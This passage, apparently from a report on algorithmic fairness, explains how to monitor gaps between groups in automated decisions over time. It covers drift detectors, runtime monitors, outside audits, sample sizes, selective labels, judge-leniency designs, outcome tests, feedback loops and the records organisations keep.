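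*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a general recipe that needs no assumption about the shape of the data. Suppose a new sceptic with 1 unit joins at every pair and all of them keep betting. If the game is fair, their expected total after t pairs is at most t, because they have brought t units between them. A false alarm set to go off when the total reaches 10,000 therefore takes at least 10,000 pairs on average. The topped-up wealth W never exceeds that total, so a false alarm based on W takes at least as long. In the example above, a threshold of 10,000 means detection about 600 pairs after the change, whether the fair period lasted a month or ten years. The original test is quicker if the change comes within roughly the first 1,700 pairs, and slower after that. Since nobody knows the size of the future gap, *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes running several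 stakes side by side and averaging them.

The oldest detector of this kind is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which comes from factory quality control. It adds up how far each new gap exceeds a target plus a little slack, and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \text{gap}_t - \text{target} - \text{slack})$$

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a cumulative sum test to the gap in selection rates of 21 models, after a correction meant to narrow that gap. The target was 0.10, the slack 0.01 and the alarm level 0.10. One income model still had a gap of 0.193 after correction. This exceeded the target plus slack by 0.083, which was added to the running total at each step and set off the alarm at the second.

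Like that one, eight other models triggered an alarm within two steps, because the correction had never brought their gaps below the target. Five met the target at first. Narla then widened their gaps at a steady rate, 60% of the way back to their size before correction, and the alarm came seven or eight steps into the shift. The other seven triggered no alarm. In one of these, the gap rose from 0.010 to about 0.13, above the target, but the simulation ended before enough excess had built up. The drift was synthetic and Narla chose its size, so the exercise shows how the arithmetic behaves but doesn't measure how often real gaps drift. All five late detections came from the same law school data.

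CUSUM's alarm level is hard to set, because a level that is too low causes false alarms and one that is too high misses real shifts. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found that the natural approach of tuning it on a stretch of data in which nothing changed can fail. They generated artificial patients for 16 diseases and monitored the gap in error rates between groups. False alarms and missed shifts depended far more on the random batch of patients being monitored than on the disease, so a level tuned on one batch did not carry over to the next.

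E-detectors avoid this tuning, but their guarantee depends on statistical assumptions about the stream before the change. Real streams often have seasons, backlogs and repeat applicants, which can violate those assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that e-detectors, replayed on the output of deployed forecasting systems, raised an alarm in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold tried. Those systems made forecasts, with no groups to compare, but the advice to publish the number of alarms on data known to be clean next to any claim about error rates applies here too. The paper also reports that the automatic response to the alarms did the damage, which is a reason to have a person investigate before anything changes.

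A test can be designed to ignore some causes of false alarms. In a recession, for example, more borrowers default, which triggers any check on the average predicted risk. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests only whether the model still separates risky loans from safe ones as sharply as it should. A lender could run such a test within each group, but it would not detect a rise in a group's default risk that was even on the scale the model uses. The lender would need a separate check for that, because such a rise still leaves the group's scores too low.

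### Monitors that run beside the system

Computer scientists have long used "runtime verification", in which a small program monitors a larger one, such as a drone's control software, and raises an alert when the larger program breaks a rule. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) applies this to gaps in outcomes between groups. Its monitor keeps a few counters for each group and, after every decision, estimates the gap with a margin of error. Each update took less than a millisecond in the paper's lending and college admission examples.

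The margin is conservative because its formula assumes the widest possible spread in the data. Estimating a difference in selection rates to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 2,950 people in each group, whereas a conventional interval would need about 280 if both rates were near 10%. The monitor also assumes that the decision-maker never changes. An organisation that retrains its model, for instance, has to restart the counters, or the estimate will mix decisions from the old and new models.

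*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), by the same team, describes a companion monitor that does not assume the population stays the same. It tracks the difference between two groups' average credit scores while lending changes those scores. The monitor needs a "change function" that gives the effect of each event. In the paper's example, a repayment raises the borrower's score by one point, which raises the average of a group of N people by 1/N. The researchers could write this rule themselves because they were running a simulation, but a real lender would have to estimate it.

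The early versions also didn't solve the problem of repeated looks. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, distinguish a weaker guarantee, that the interval contains the true gap with 95% probability at any single moment, from a stronger one, that with 95% probability all the intervals contain it for as long as the monitor runs. Their earlier monitors gave only the weaker guarantee, so a manager who watched the display and acted the first time the interval excluded zero had the same problem as with the twelve monthly tests. The newer monitors offer both, but the stronger guarantee requires wider intervals.

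*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool of the same name, designed to be convenient. The user writes a one-line rule, such as "warn if the false positive rates of two groups differ by more than 0.1", chooses whether to count the whole history or a recent window, and watches a live chart. (ADWIN, a drift detector that researchers have tried on surgical records, sets the length of such a window automatically.) The team connected the tool to the European Union's public database of content moderation decisions and looked at the Google Play Store in December 2025. Automated systems made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% on weekdays but approached 100% at weekends. A plausible explanation is that German-speaking moderators work Monday to Friday. Gaps between groups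 can follow a weekly cycle like this one, which a daily alarm would wrongly flag as drift.

FairMon decides when to warn by comparing an estimate with a threshold, without a significance test. The user can start every group with some imaginary cases to reduce early false alarms. An earlier paper, *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), shows the effect on simulated hiring. If each group starts with 24 imaginary applicants, half of them hired, and two men are hired and two women rejected in the first week, the hiring rates are 14/26 and 12/26, a gap of about 8 percentage points instead of 100. A fair hiring system triggered no warnings, while a system that hired 50% of men and 20% of women triggered them constantly after about 85 time steps.

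The same team replayed Florida records from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The monitor gave no result for the first two years because a false positive can be confirmed only after two years without a new offence. Less than a month later, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants had crossed the 10-point threshold.

Imaginary cases can also create a gap between groups. The COMPAS replay added 100 to each group, half of them high-risk. Suppose a system flags 20% of a group of 2,000 and 20% of a group of 50. With the imaginary cases added, the large group's estimated rate is (400 + 50)/2,100, or 21%, and the small group's is (10 + 50)/150, or 40%. This triggers the warning even though the system flags both groups at the same rate. Setting the high-risk share of the imaginary cases to the system's overall rate instead of 50% avoids this.

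### Audits from outside, with a tolerance

A regulator or journalist may have to test a system by sending it cases, often with a limit on how many. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) studied how many cases such an audit takes when a gap of up to 5 points between groups is acceptable. After each answer, their test compares whether a gap above or below 5 points fits the data better. It stops when one fits sufficiently better than the other, or when it reaches 4,000 cases. They also varied what the auditor could see: only the decision, the predicted probability as well, or the raw score from which the model calculates that probability.

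| Census records and measure | True gap | Decisions only | Probabilities | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, selection rate | 17 points | 191 cases | 94 | 77 |
| California, selection rate | 9 points | 2,349 cases | 2,157 | 708 |
| California, true positive rate | 2 points | 2,711 cases | 1,060 | Mostly no verdict |
| US, true positive rate | 8 points | Mostly no verdict | Mostly no verdict | Mostly no verdict |

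More access saved many cases when the measure was the selection rate. With true positive rates, where the audit can use only people who have the outcome, the benefit was patchy. In California, where the gap was within the tolerance, probabilities cut the audit to less than half as many cases, but raw scores mostly led to no verdict. In the US records neither helped. In the last row, an auditor who saw only decisions reached the right verdict in 4 of 20 runs and none in the other 16. (With probabilities or raw scores, the test also measures a slightly different thing, the gap in average scores.)

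Pitsiorlas and colleagues contrast this with a fixed-sample test on the same true positive rates, which was right every time. But that test could hardly be wrong, because it used all 3,362 available records and the researchers had calculated the "true" gap from those same records. They also say that their stopping limits carry no exact error guarantee. Still, the pattern is believable and matters for law. If a rule limits the gap to 5 points, a system with a gap of 7 or 8 may break the rule for a long time before an outside auditor can prove it.

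### How many people a comparison needs

For a single comparison of two rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.842 to 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. For false negative rates of 10% and 15% it gives 686, or about 690.

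Those 690 must all be people who have the outcome, because only they can be false negatives. The monitor therefore needs about 3,400 people per group if the base rate is 20%, and about 34,000 if it is 2%. An office that handles 500 people a month from the smaller group would wait almost six years to reach 34,000 and make a single comparison, and checking along the way would normally require even more people. Comparing false positive rates of 10% and 15% at the same 2% base rate would take only 700 people per group, since nearly everyone lacks the outcome and can be a false positive. A monitor of a rare outcome will therefore detect unequal false positive rates years before unequal false negative rates, even where false negatives do more harm.

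If the comparator group is so large that its 10% rate is practically certain, the smaller group needs about 320 people with the outcome instead of 690. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more people, about 2,500 per group to tell 10% from 12.5%. These figures assume that the office learns everyone's outcome, but many systems produce selective labels, which are outcomes known only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

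Whether a gap is statistically significant depends partly on how large the groups are. Roy and colleagues examined 15 ways of dividing their artificial patients, such as by race, income or housing. The size of a gap correlated only moderately with the number of diseases for which it was significant (a rank correlation of 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable in the data. Publishing that smallest detectable gap beside each result would let readers tell whether a nonsignificant result reflects no difference or too few people to detect one.

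### Small groups and combined groups

Many monitors leave out groups below a minimum size because very small groups can produce extreme gaps in error rates. In Narla's COMPAS test data, the largest gap for one model was 1.000, the maximum possible, and it came from two groups made up of seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Without those groups, the largest gap was 0.296.

A minimum group size can hide the group with the worst result. Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, tested a monitoring system on 32,561 census records, using a simple rule that predicts high income from education. The rule predicted high income for 42.9% of Asian and Pacific Islander people and 10.0% of Native Americans, a gap of 0.330. Raising the minimum group size to 500 excluded the 311 Native Americans and the 271 people recorded as "Other", which reduced the reported gap to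 0.288.

With 311 people, a rate of 10% has a margin of error from roughly 7% to 14%, so chance cannot explain a gap of 33 points. Yang presents the exclusion of this group as the intended removal of noise, but it hid a real result and improved the system's headline number although nobody's treatment had changed. Both figures were far above the alarm level of 0.10, so the alarm would still have gone off. It might not have if the gap had been closer to that level, and a group that never reaches 500 people in a reporting period would never appear.

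A margin of error separates the two cases better than a head count does. The margins for the eight COMPAS defendants cover almost the whole scale, while those for the 311 Native Americans do not. Pooling data from several quarters narrows the margin for a group that is too small in a single quarter. Small numbers can also identify individuals, and Yang too gives this as a reason to withhold them. In that case the monitor can still calculate the gap internally and list the omitted groups in the published version.

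Combining attributes quickly reduces the number of people in each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands give 40 combinations, so 10,000 people spread evenly across them leave 250 in each. If the system's underlying flag rate is 10% in every combination, the highest and lowest observed rates will still differ by about 8 points on average by chance. With two groups of 250, the expected difference is about 2 points. A monitor that reports the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups will therefore show a larger gap whenever someone adds a category. Roy and colleagues named three combinations in advance and tested only those, which limits the number of comparisons but misses gaps in any combination they didn't name.

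Statisticians often handle small groups by partial pooling, which moves each small group's estimate towards what the larger groups suggest. For example, suppose the system wrongly flags 8 of 40 older women from one minority, or 20%, while the general patterns for age, sex and ethnicity suggest 10%. If those patterns count for as much as 60 people, the estimate is (8 + 6)/(40 + 60), or 14%. With 80 wrongly flagged out of 400, it would be (80 + 6)/(400 + 60), or about 19%, because the group's own data now count for much more than the general patterns. In practice, a statistical model sets the weight according to how much combinations of age, sex and ethnicity seem to differ from the general patterns. Partial pooling gives fewer false alarms in small groups, but it also shrinks the estimate of a real gap that exists only in one combination, so the raw counts should appear next to the pooled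 estimate.

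## Outcomes that are missing, late or shaped by the decision

Error rates compare a system's decisions with people's later behavior, which the decision itself often makes impossible to observe. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. In machine learning, a recorded outcome is called a "label", and this problem is known as selective labels.

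Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of those 600 repay, so its precision is 90%. Its false negative rate, the share of would-be repayers it refused, depends on the 400 people who never got a loan. If none of them would have repaid, the rate is 0. If all of them would have, it is 400 ÷ 940, or 43%. The lender can't tell from its records where in that range the true rate lies.

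A common requirement is that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval in each group. A lender can't check this using approved applicants alone. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that the gap between groups is always zero among approved applicants, because all of them got a loan. A lender that approved 90% of the men who would repay and 10% of the women who would repay would still report no gap.

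### Approving a few people by lot

The most direct remedy is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. If the lender approves 50 of the 400 this way and 30 repay, then about 240 of the 400 would have repaid. The false negative rate, the share of applicants who would repay but were refused, is then about 240 ÷ 780, or 31%. The lender doesn't need a theory about how refused applicants behave, because the 50 were chosen at random from among them.

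Chance still affects results from 50 people, and the margin of error runs from about 25% to 35%. If the lender draws 50 people from each of two such groups, the margin on the gap between them is about 7 points either way. Halving that margin takes 200 people per group.

The sample also costs money. If a default loses $5,000 and a repaid loan earns $500, the 50 loans lose a net $85,000. The lender can reduce this loss by sampling unevenly, such as by approving one in four of the people just below the cut-off and one in twenty of the others. Each approved person is then weighted to represent four applicants in the first group or twenty in the second. Large weights make the estimate noisier, and it still leaves out applicants who had no chance of approval.

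Whether it is acceptable to decide cases by lottery depends on who could be harmed. If a borrower approved at random defaults, the lender loses money and the borrower's credit record is damaged. Releasing defendants at random could put other people at risk, and withholding a treatment that works from randomly chosen patients is hard to defend. Random checks on benefit claims, which the UK's welfare department uses, are easier to justify because a check is a smaller burden and everyone has the same chance of one. Lotteries are also easier to defend close to the cut-off, where the decision could have gone either way, but a sample taken only there gives no information about people well below it.

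### Reporting the whole range

An organisation that cannot randomise can publish worst-case bounds, like the 0 to 43% above, but these are often too wide to be useful for comparing groups. If the lender approves only 400 of 1,000 applicants in a second group and 360 repay, that group's false negative rate lies between 0 and 63%. It could therefore be up to 63 points higher than the first group's rate or up to 43 points lower. A plausible assumption may not narrow the range much. If refused applicants would repay no more often than approved ones, the first group's upper limit falls only from 43% to 40%. Bounds are most useful where refusals are rare. A lender that approves 950 of 1,000 people, of whom 855 repay, has wrongly refused at most 50 of the 905 who would repay, or 5.5%.

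Some conclusions hold whatever the missing outcomes are. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives a method for checking whether an existing decision rule could be an efficient compromise between accuracy in each of two groups and equal selection rates. If the rule would be inefficient under every possible set of missing outcomes, the researchers can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and keeps selection rates at least as equal. The result is theoretical so far, and the team is still developing software and applications.

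Analysts can estimate the trade-off exactly if outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded information would repay at the same rate. Loan officers can break this assumption by acting on impressions they don't record. A fully automated lender satisfies it because its software uses only recorded information. But if the lender applies a strict cut-off, no approved applicant has the same recorded information as a refused one, so there are no matching applicants to compare.

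### Strict and lenient judges

Where people make the final decision, differences in how lenient they are can help estimate some of the missing outcomes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, decided by 268 judges. The city rotates judges between shifts, so judges who work in the same court at the same time see similar defendants. Lenient judges release more people, including riskier ones, so a larger share of the people they release miss court or are rearrested. If a judge released everybody, that share would be the average risk of all defendants. No judge did, but several released more than 90%, so Arnold and his co-authors estimated the average by extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

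| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released, then missed court or rearrested | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Detained, so outcome unknown | 23.3% | 30.5% |
| Worst-case bounds on average risk | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% |
| Average risk estimated from lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| False positive rate: detained, among people who would have done neither | 14% | 18% |
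| False negative rate: released, among people who would have done either | 59% | 53% |

Of all white defendants, 56.3% were released and caused no later trouble (76.7 − 20.4). An estimated 65.4% would have caused none if released (100 − 34.6). Judges therefore released about 86% of the white defendants who would have caused no trouble (56.3 ÷ 65.4) and detained the other 14%, which is their error rate for these defendants.

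After adjusting for court and time, Arnold and colleagues found a racial gap in release rates of 6.8 percentage points. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was still 4.2 points. Two other ways of extending the trend gave 5.4 points. This gap would be zero only if Black defendants' average risk were 51.6%, which is 17 points higher than white defendants' average risk. Bounds based on a release rate of 90%, which don't require extending the trend, put the gap between 4 and 7 points.

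The method assumes that judges get comparable cases, that they affect misconduct only through release, and that a judge who is lenient in one court is also lenient in others. When the team relaxed the last assumption, the estimates stayed similar, but some became too imprecise to rule out zero. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) reports that Philadelphia bail records contradicted the usual assumptions behind such designs for three of four types of offence, though not for all cases together. The New York method does not need one of these assumptions, that judges rank defendants' suitability for release in the same order. Small groups are also harder to study with this method. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022), which applies it to immigrants, notes that it needs several judges who have each handled several immigrants' cases.

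The same approach can test software. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained a model on the New York records and had it recommend release as often as the judges did. It recommended release for white defendants 10.4 points more often than for Black defendants, and the gap was still 7.9 points between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An estimate from released defendants alone was only 1.2 points lower, so selective labels had little effect on the estimate here. But the judges had decided whom to release, so the released group included people whom the model would have detained. If the model had made the decisions, the released group would have included none of these people.

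A fully automated system with one cut-off has no strict and lenient judges to compare. An organisation might instead compare periods or branches with different cut-offs, but it has to assume that their applicants were otherwise alike, and drift makes that doubtful.

### Estimates made before outcomes arrive

Some outcomes arrive late. In the replay of COMPAS records by Baumeister and colleagues, the monitor had to wait two years for them. Bad outcomes are also confirmed sooner than good ones, because a rearrest is known at once, while confirming that someone was not rearrested within two years takes the full two years. If 400 of 1,000 released people will be rearrested within two years, 100 of them in the first three months, then after three months the only confirmed outcomes are those 100 rearrests. A monitor that counts only confirmed outcomes would put the two-year rearrest rate at 100%,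 and one that treats everyone else as a success would put it at 10%, when the true rate is 40%.

The remedy is to compare each month's cases after the same length of follow-up. A short follow-up gives earlier warning, but if events happen sooner in one group, it can show a gap between groups that have the same two-year rate.

Some researchers try to estimate gaps before any outcomes arrive. In the 2022 workshop paper *Estimating Fairness in the Absence of Ground-Truth Labels*, Bao, Dai and colleagues asked whether existing methods for estimating a live model's performance could also estimate its fairness, and proposed criteria for judging those methods. The simplest approach is to assume that the predicted risks are accurate. In the earlier example of 240 flagged people with an average risk of 67% and 760 others with an average of 5%, this gives the correct false positive rate, 10%, without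 any outcomes.

This works only while the scores stay calibrated. If a new treatment halves the risk for everyone in one group, the estimate stays at 10% although the true rate rises to 18%, and the monitor won't detect the new gap until the outcomes come in.

A second model can also fill in missing outcomes, by predicting whether each refused applicant would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues show how its errors distort a comparison of the groups' repayment rates:

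$$\text{estimated gap} = \text{true gap} + r_B\,\varepsilon_B - r_A\,\varepsilon_A$$

Here r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and ε is the average error in the predictions for those people. If the model underestimates their repayment by 10 points in both groups, and the lender refuses 40% of group A and 60% of group B, the estimated repayment rates are 4 points too low for A and 6 points too low for B. The same prediction error in both groups therefore creates a false gap of 2 points.

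Valdrighi and colleagues limit ε by using applicants approved under earlier versions of the lending policy. This works only if some of those applicants resemble the people the lender now refuses. In partly simulated settings, their algorithm achieved about the same fairness and performance as one that had access to every outcome, partly by approving some applicants whose outcomes were uncertain in order to learn from them.

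### Alerts that prevent what they predict

If a hospital's software predicts that a patient will be readmitted, and a follow-up appointment prevents it, the records show a false alarm. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, explain that this makes the software's precision look lower than it is. Sepsis warnings have the same problem. TREWS, an example in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Patients with high scores may get more than standard care, so their outcomes don't show whether the estimate was right.

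The effect can reverse the meaning of a gap between groups. In the table, each group has 100 flagged patients whose true risk is 60% if untreated, and an appointment halves that risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 |
| Given an appointment | 90 | 30 |
| Readmitted despite an appointment | 27 | 9 |
| Readmitted without an appointment | 6 | 42 |
| Observed precision | 33% | 51% |

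The software was equally right about both groups, but it appears to work much worse for group A because that group received far more help. An organisation that tried to close the gap by raising group A's cut-off would take appointments away from people who benefit from them. Retraining on these records could do the same, because the new model would learn to score patients like those in group A as low-risk.

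The monitor therefore needs a record of who was treated. It can then compare the groups using only untreated patients, giving extra weight to those who resemble the treated ones. The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the clinicians' choices, and it fails if clinicians treat every flagged patient. The alternative is to assign treatment at random for some patients, which may be acceptable for an extra appointment but not for sepsis treatment.

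Feng and colleagues also compare criteria a monitor might test. A minimum value for overall precision is easy to interpret but can hide a decline in one group. Separate minimums for each group are stricter, but they need more data and many more tests. The strictest criterion is that predicted risks are not too extreme for any subgroup. Testing it may reveal a problem sooner, but an alarm might concern only a tiny subgroup or a fault present at launch.

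Some alerts help cause the outcome they predict. Feng and colleagues list as one possible bias that hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the software earlier marked as high-risk.

### When success rates mislead

Precision can still be measured despite selective labels when the decision reveals the outcome without changing it. A police search, for example, shows whether a driver has contraband. For this reason, economists compare success rates across groups using the outcome test, which Gary Becker proposed in 1957. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers seem to be searching its members on weaker evidence.

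An outcome test can mislead even with perfect data. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example in which officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. The test suggests discrimination against Black drivers, although officers applied the same standard to everyone. This problem, called inframarginality, arises because the success rate averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, so it can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same.

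Comparing success rates can also miss discrimination. In Raleigh, North Carolina, police searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. Taken alone, these success rates suggest that police searched white drivers on weaker evidence. But Simoiu and colleagues estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband reached 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers. Those estimates depend on an assumption about how risk is distributed within each group.

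In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) propose a simpler remedy, comparing selection rates as well as outcomes. If police search one group more often and with less success, the test indicates discrimination against that group. If the two comparisons conflict, the test is inconclusive. Across 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022, the combined test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

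The combined test is correct if one group's share of the people at each level of risk steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. This condition can fail when officers can tell risky from safe people more easily in one group. Simoiu and colleagues had earlier described such a case, which they called ordinary. In it, police search one group more often (71% against 64%) and with less success (39% against 44%), yet apply the lower threshold to the other group. Gaebler and Goel respond with data on loans, law school, bail and police stops. The condition held approximately in these data, and the test almost never pointed the wrong way in simulations. This evidence is encouraging, but selective labels affect it too, because they had to estimate loan applicants' risk from people who had received loans.

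An automated system's cut-off is usually on record, so a monitor doesn't have to infer it. The monitor can compare outcomes between groups among people just past the cut-off, for example those with predicted risks between 50% and 55% if the cut-off is 50%. Within such a narrow band, differences in how each group's risks are spread hardly affect the comparison, so a gap in outcomes means that the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. The drawback is that few people fall within the band.

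### Recorded outcomes that carry bias

Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In the best-known case, an American model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 understated Black patients' health needs because it used health costs as a proxy for need. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* (Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues, 2023).

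Comparing predicted with actual costs would not have revealed the problem, because the costs were accurate. Finding it required data on a second outcome, patients' actual health. Nazer and colleagues describe a similar problem in cancer screening. Doctors find more cancer in places where they screen more people, so a model trained on diagnoses directs further screening to the same places. When the model predicts no cancer and nobody screens the patient, the prediction counts as correct in the monitoring data even if the patient has cancer.

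Arrests are a common substitute measure for crimes, including in the tool that US federal prisons use to predict reoffending. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people, 300 of whom commit a new offence, and a perfect tool flags exactly those 300. If police arrest half of the offenders in group A and 80% in group B, there are 150 recorded rearrests in group A and 240 in group B. The tool's recorded precision is then 50% in group A and 80% in group B, and its recorded false positive rate is 18% (150 ÷ 850) in group A and 8% (60 ÷ 760) in group B. The tool appears to treat group A unfairly, but the only difference between the groups is that police arrest a larger share of the offenders in group B.

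Arnold and colleagues faced this problem in New York. If police were more likely to rearrest Black defendants who had committed a new crime, they would have overestimated Black defendants' risk and understated the unequal treatment. They therefore repeated the analysis using only missed court dates, which depend less on policing, and got similar results.

Staff decisions are also a poor measure of outcomes. If an office records fraud whenever a caseworker stops a payment, the system's measured accuracy is only its agreement with caseworkers. If caseworkers see the system's score before deciding, agreement may rise because they trust the score. The office can have a second caseworker review some of the files without seeing the score. It can also check how often appeals overturn decisions in each group, though this leaves out people who do not appeal.

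### Feedback loops

Biased records can grow more biased each time they feed back into the system. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends a police officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

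With equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and the early random draws, so the system never detects that the rates are equal. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, it eventually sends every patrol to the area with the 11% rate.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use there. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 57% of them to the area with more crime, but the urn model moved towards sending all of them there. Reports from residents reduce this distortion because they do not depend on patrols. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper sends about 60% of patrols to the area with more crime.

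One correction is to ignore a share of the crimes police find in each area equal to the share of patrols sent there. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the system ignores 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. In simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol, a commercial policing program, close to the correct shares. The analysis assumes that officers find crimes at the true rate wherever they go, and the correction might not work if they don't.

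A feedback loop can also produce reassuring monitoring data. Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, but the system predicts that 90% of crimes will be in area A and sends 90 of 100 patrols there. If one patrol in ten finds a crime, the records will show nine crimes in area A and one in area B, so the prediction will look accurate. The outcome test will show no gap either, because the success rate is 10% in both areas. Only someone who divides the crimes by the number of patrols, and asks why area A gets nine times as many patrols when the rates are equal, will see the fault.

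A benefits office that mostly checks one group's claims will find most of its overpayments in that group. Dividing each group's overpayments by the number of its claims checked is not enough to correct for this, because the office picks claims by score, and those claims may not be typical of either group. To compare the groups, the office has to check some claims chosen at random.

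## The records a monitor needs, and whether organisations have them

A benefits office that checks some claims at random still has to link each result to the score the claim received, the cut-off on that day, what the caseworker did and the claimant's ethnicity. The score may be in a vendor's software, the decision in a case file and the outcome in a payments database, and the office may never have asked about ethnicity.

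### The minimum record

The right-hand column below is a rough guide to ordinary office records, and individual organisations will differ.

| Field | What the monitor cannot do without it | Usual position |
|---|---|---|
| Case number shared across databases | Join the other fields together | Most have one, though each database may use its own |
| Dates of decision and outcome | Show a trend, or give every month's cases the same follow-up | Most have them |
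| Score | Check calibration, or work out what another cut-off would have done | Many keep it, but some overwrite it |
| Cut-off | Tell a moved cut-off from changed scores | In the software's settings, seldom with the case |
| Model version | Separate the effects of retraining from other drift | In the developer's release notes |
| The system's advice | Tell a gap in the software from a gap in how staff use it | Often missing once staff have decided |
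| Final decision | Compute selection rates | Nearly all have it |
| Money, treatment or delay that followed | Compare benefits | In payment or treatment records |
| Later outcome | Compute error rates, precision or calibration | Late, partial, and often with another organisation |
| Group, or a route to it | Compute any gap at all | Often missing |

A monitor could estimate a person's group from their name and address, or use an identifier that lets another body supply the group.

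Records need separate fields for the software's advice and the caseworker's decision. Suppose the software flags 240 of 1,000 people in each of two groups, and caseworkers dismiss 60 of the flags in group A and 20 in group B. The office then checks 18% of group A and 22% of group B. Someone who sees only the flags will miss this 4-point gap, and someone who sees only the checks will probably blame the software for it.

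A monitor needs the score from the day of the decision. If a lender rescores its customers every month and keeps only the latest score, people who missed payments will have high-risk scores partly because they missed them. The model then appears to have predicted defaults that had already happened when it produced the score.

Even an organisation that takes record-keeping seriously can lack the records a monitor needs. Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and gave journalists its code and documentation on request. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data when it reran parts of the analysis. Its new figures for the adjusted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain.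 During the live pilot, the model replaced the first screening by staff, so the city no longer had human decisions to compare it with.

The group field also needs a date and a source. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) distinguishes groups that people state themselves, groups that someone else assigns to them (from a photograph, for example) and groups that a statistical model infers. People's own answers are probably the most accurate, but many people don't give any. Labels from other people are more complete but less accurate. Inference is also less accurate, but it is common because it costs little. Switching from one source to another, or from five ethnic categories to eighteen, can change the measured gap even when every decision stays the same.

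### What organisations have in practice

Two studies from before the current wave of AI regulation found that some practitioners lacked demographic data. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 large companies and surveyed another 267 anonymously. Several teams had no demographic data about individuals, and teams often learned of unfair results from customers' complaints or the press. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on or close to algorithmic fairness. Some had no access to any personal data, while the law required others to collect demographic data and test for discrimination.

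Neither sample was random, and people who agree to talk about fairness probably work at organisations that take more interest in it than most. So the studies are better evidence of why the data are missing than of how often they are missing.

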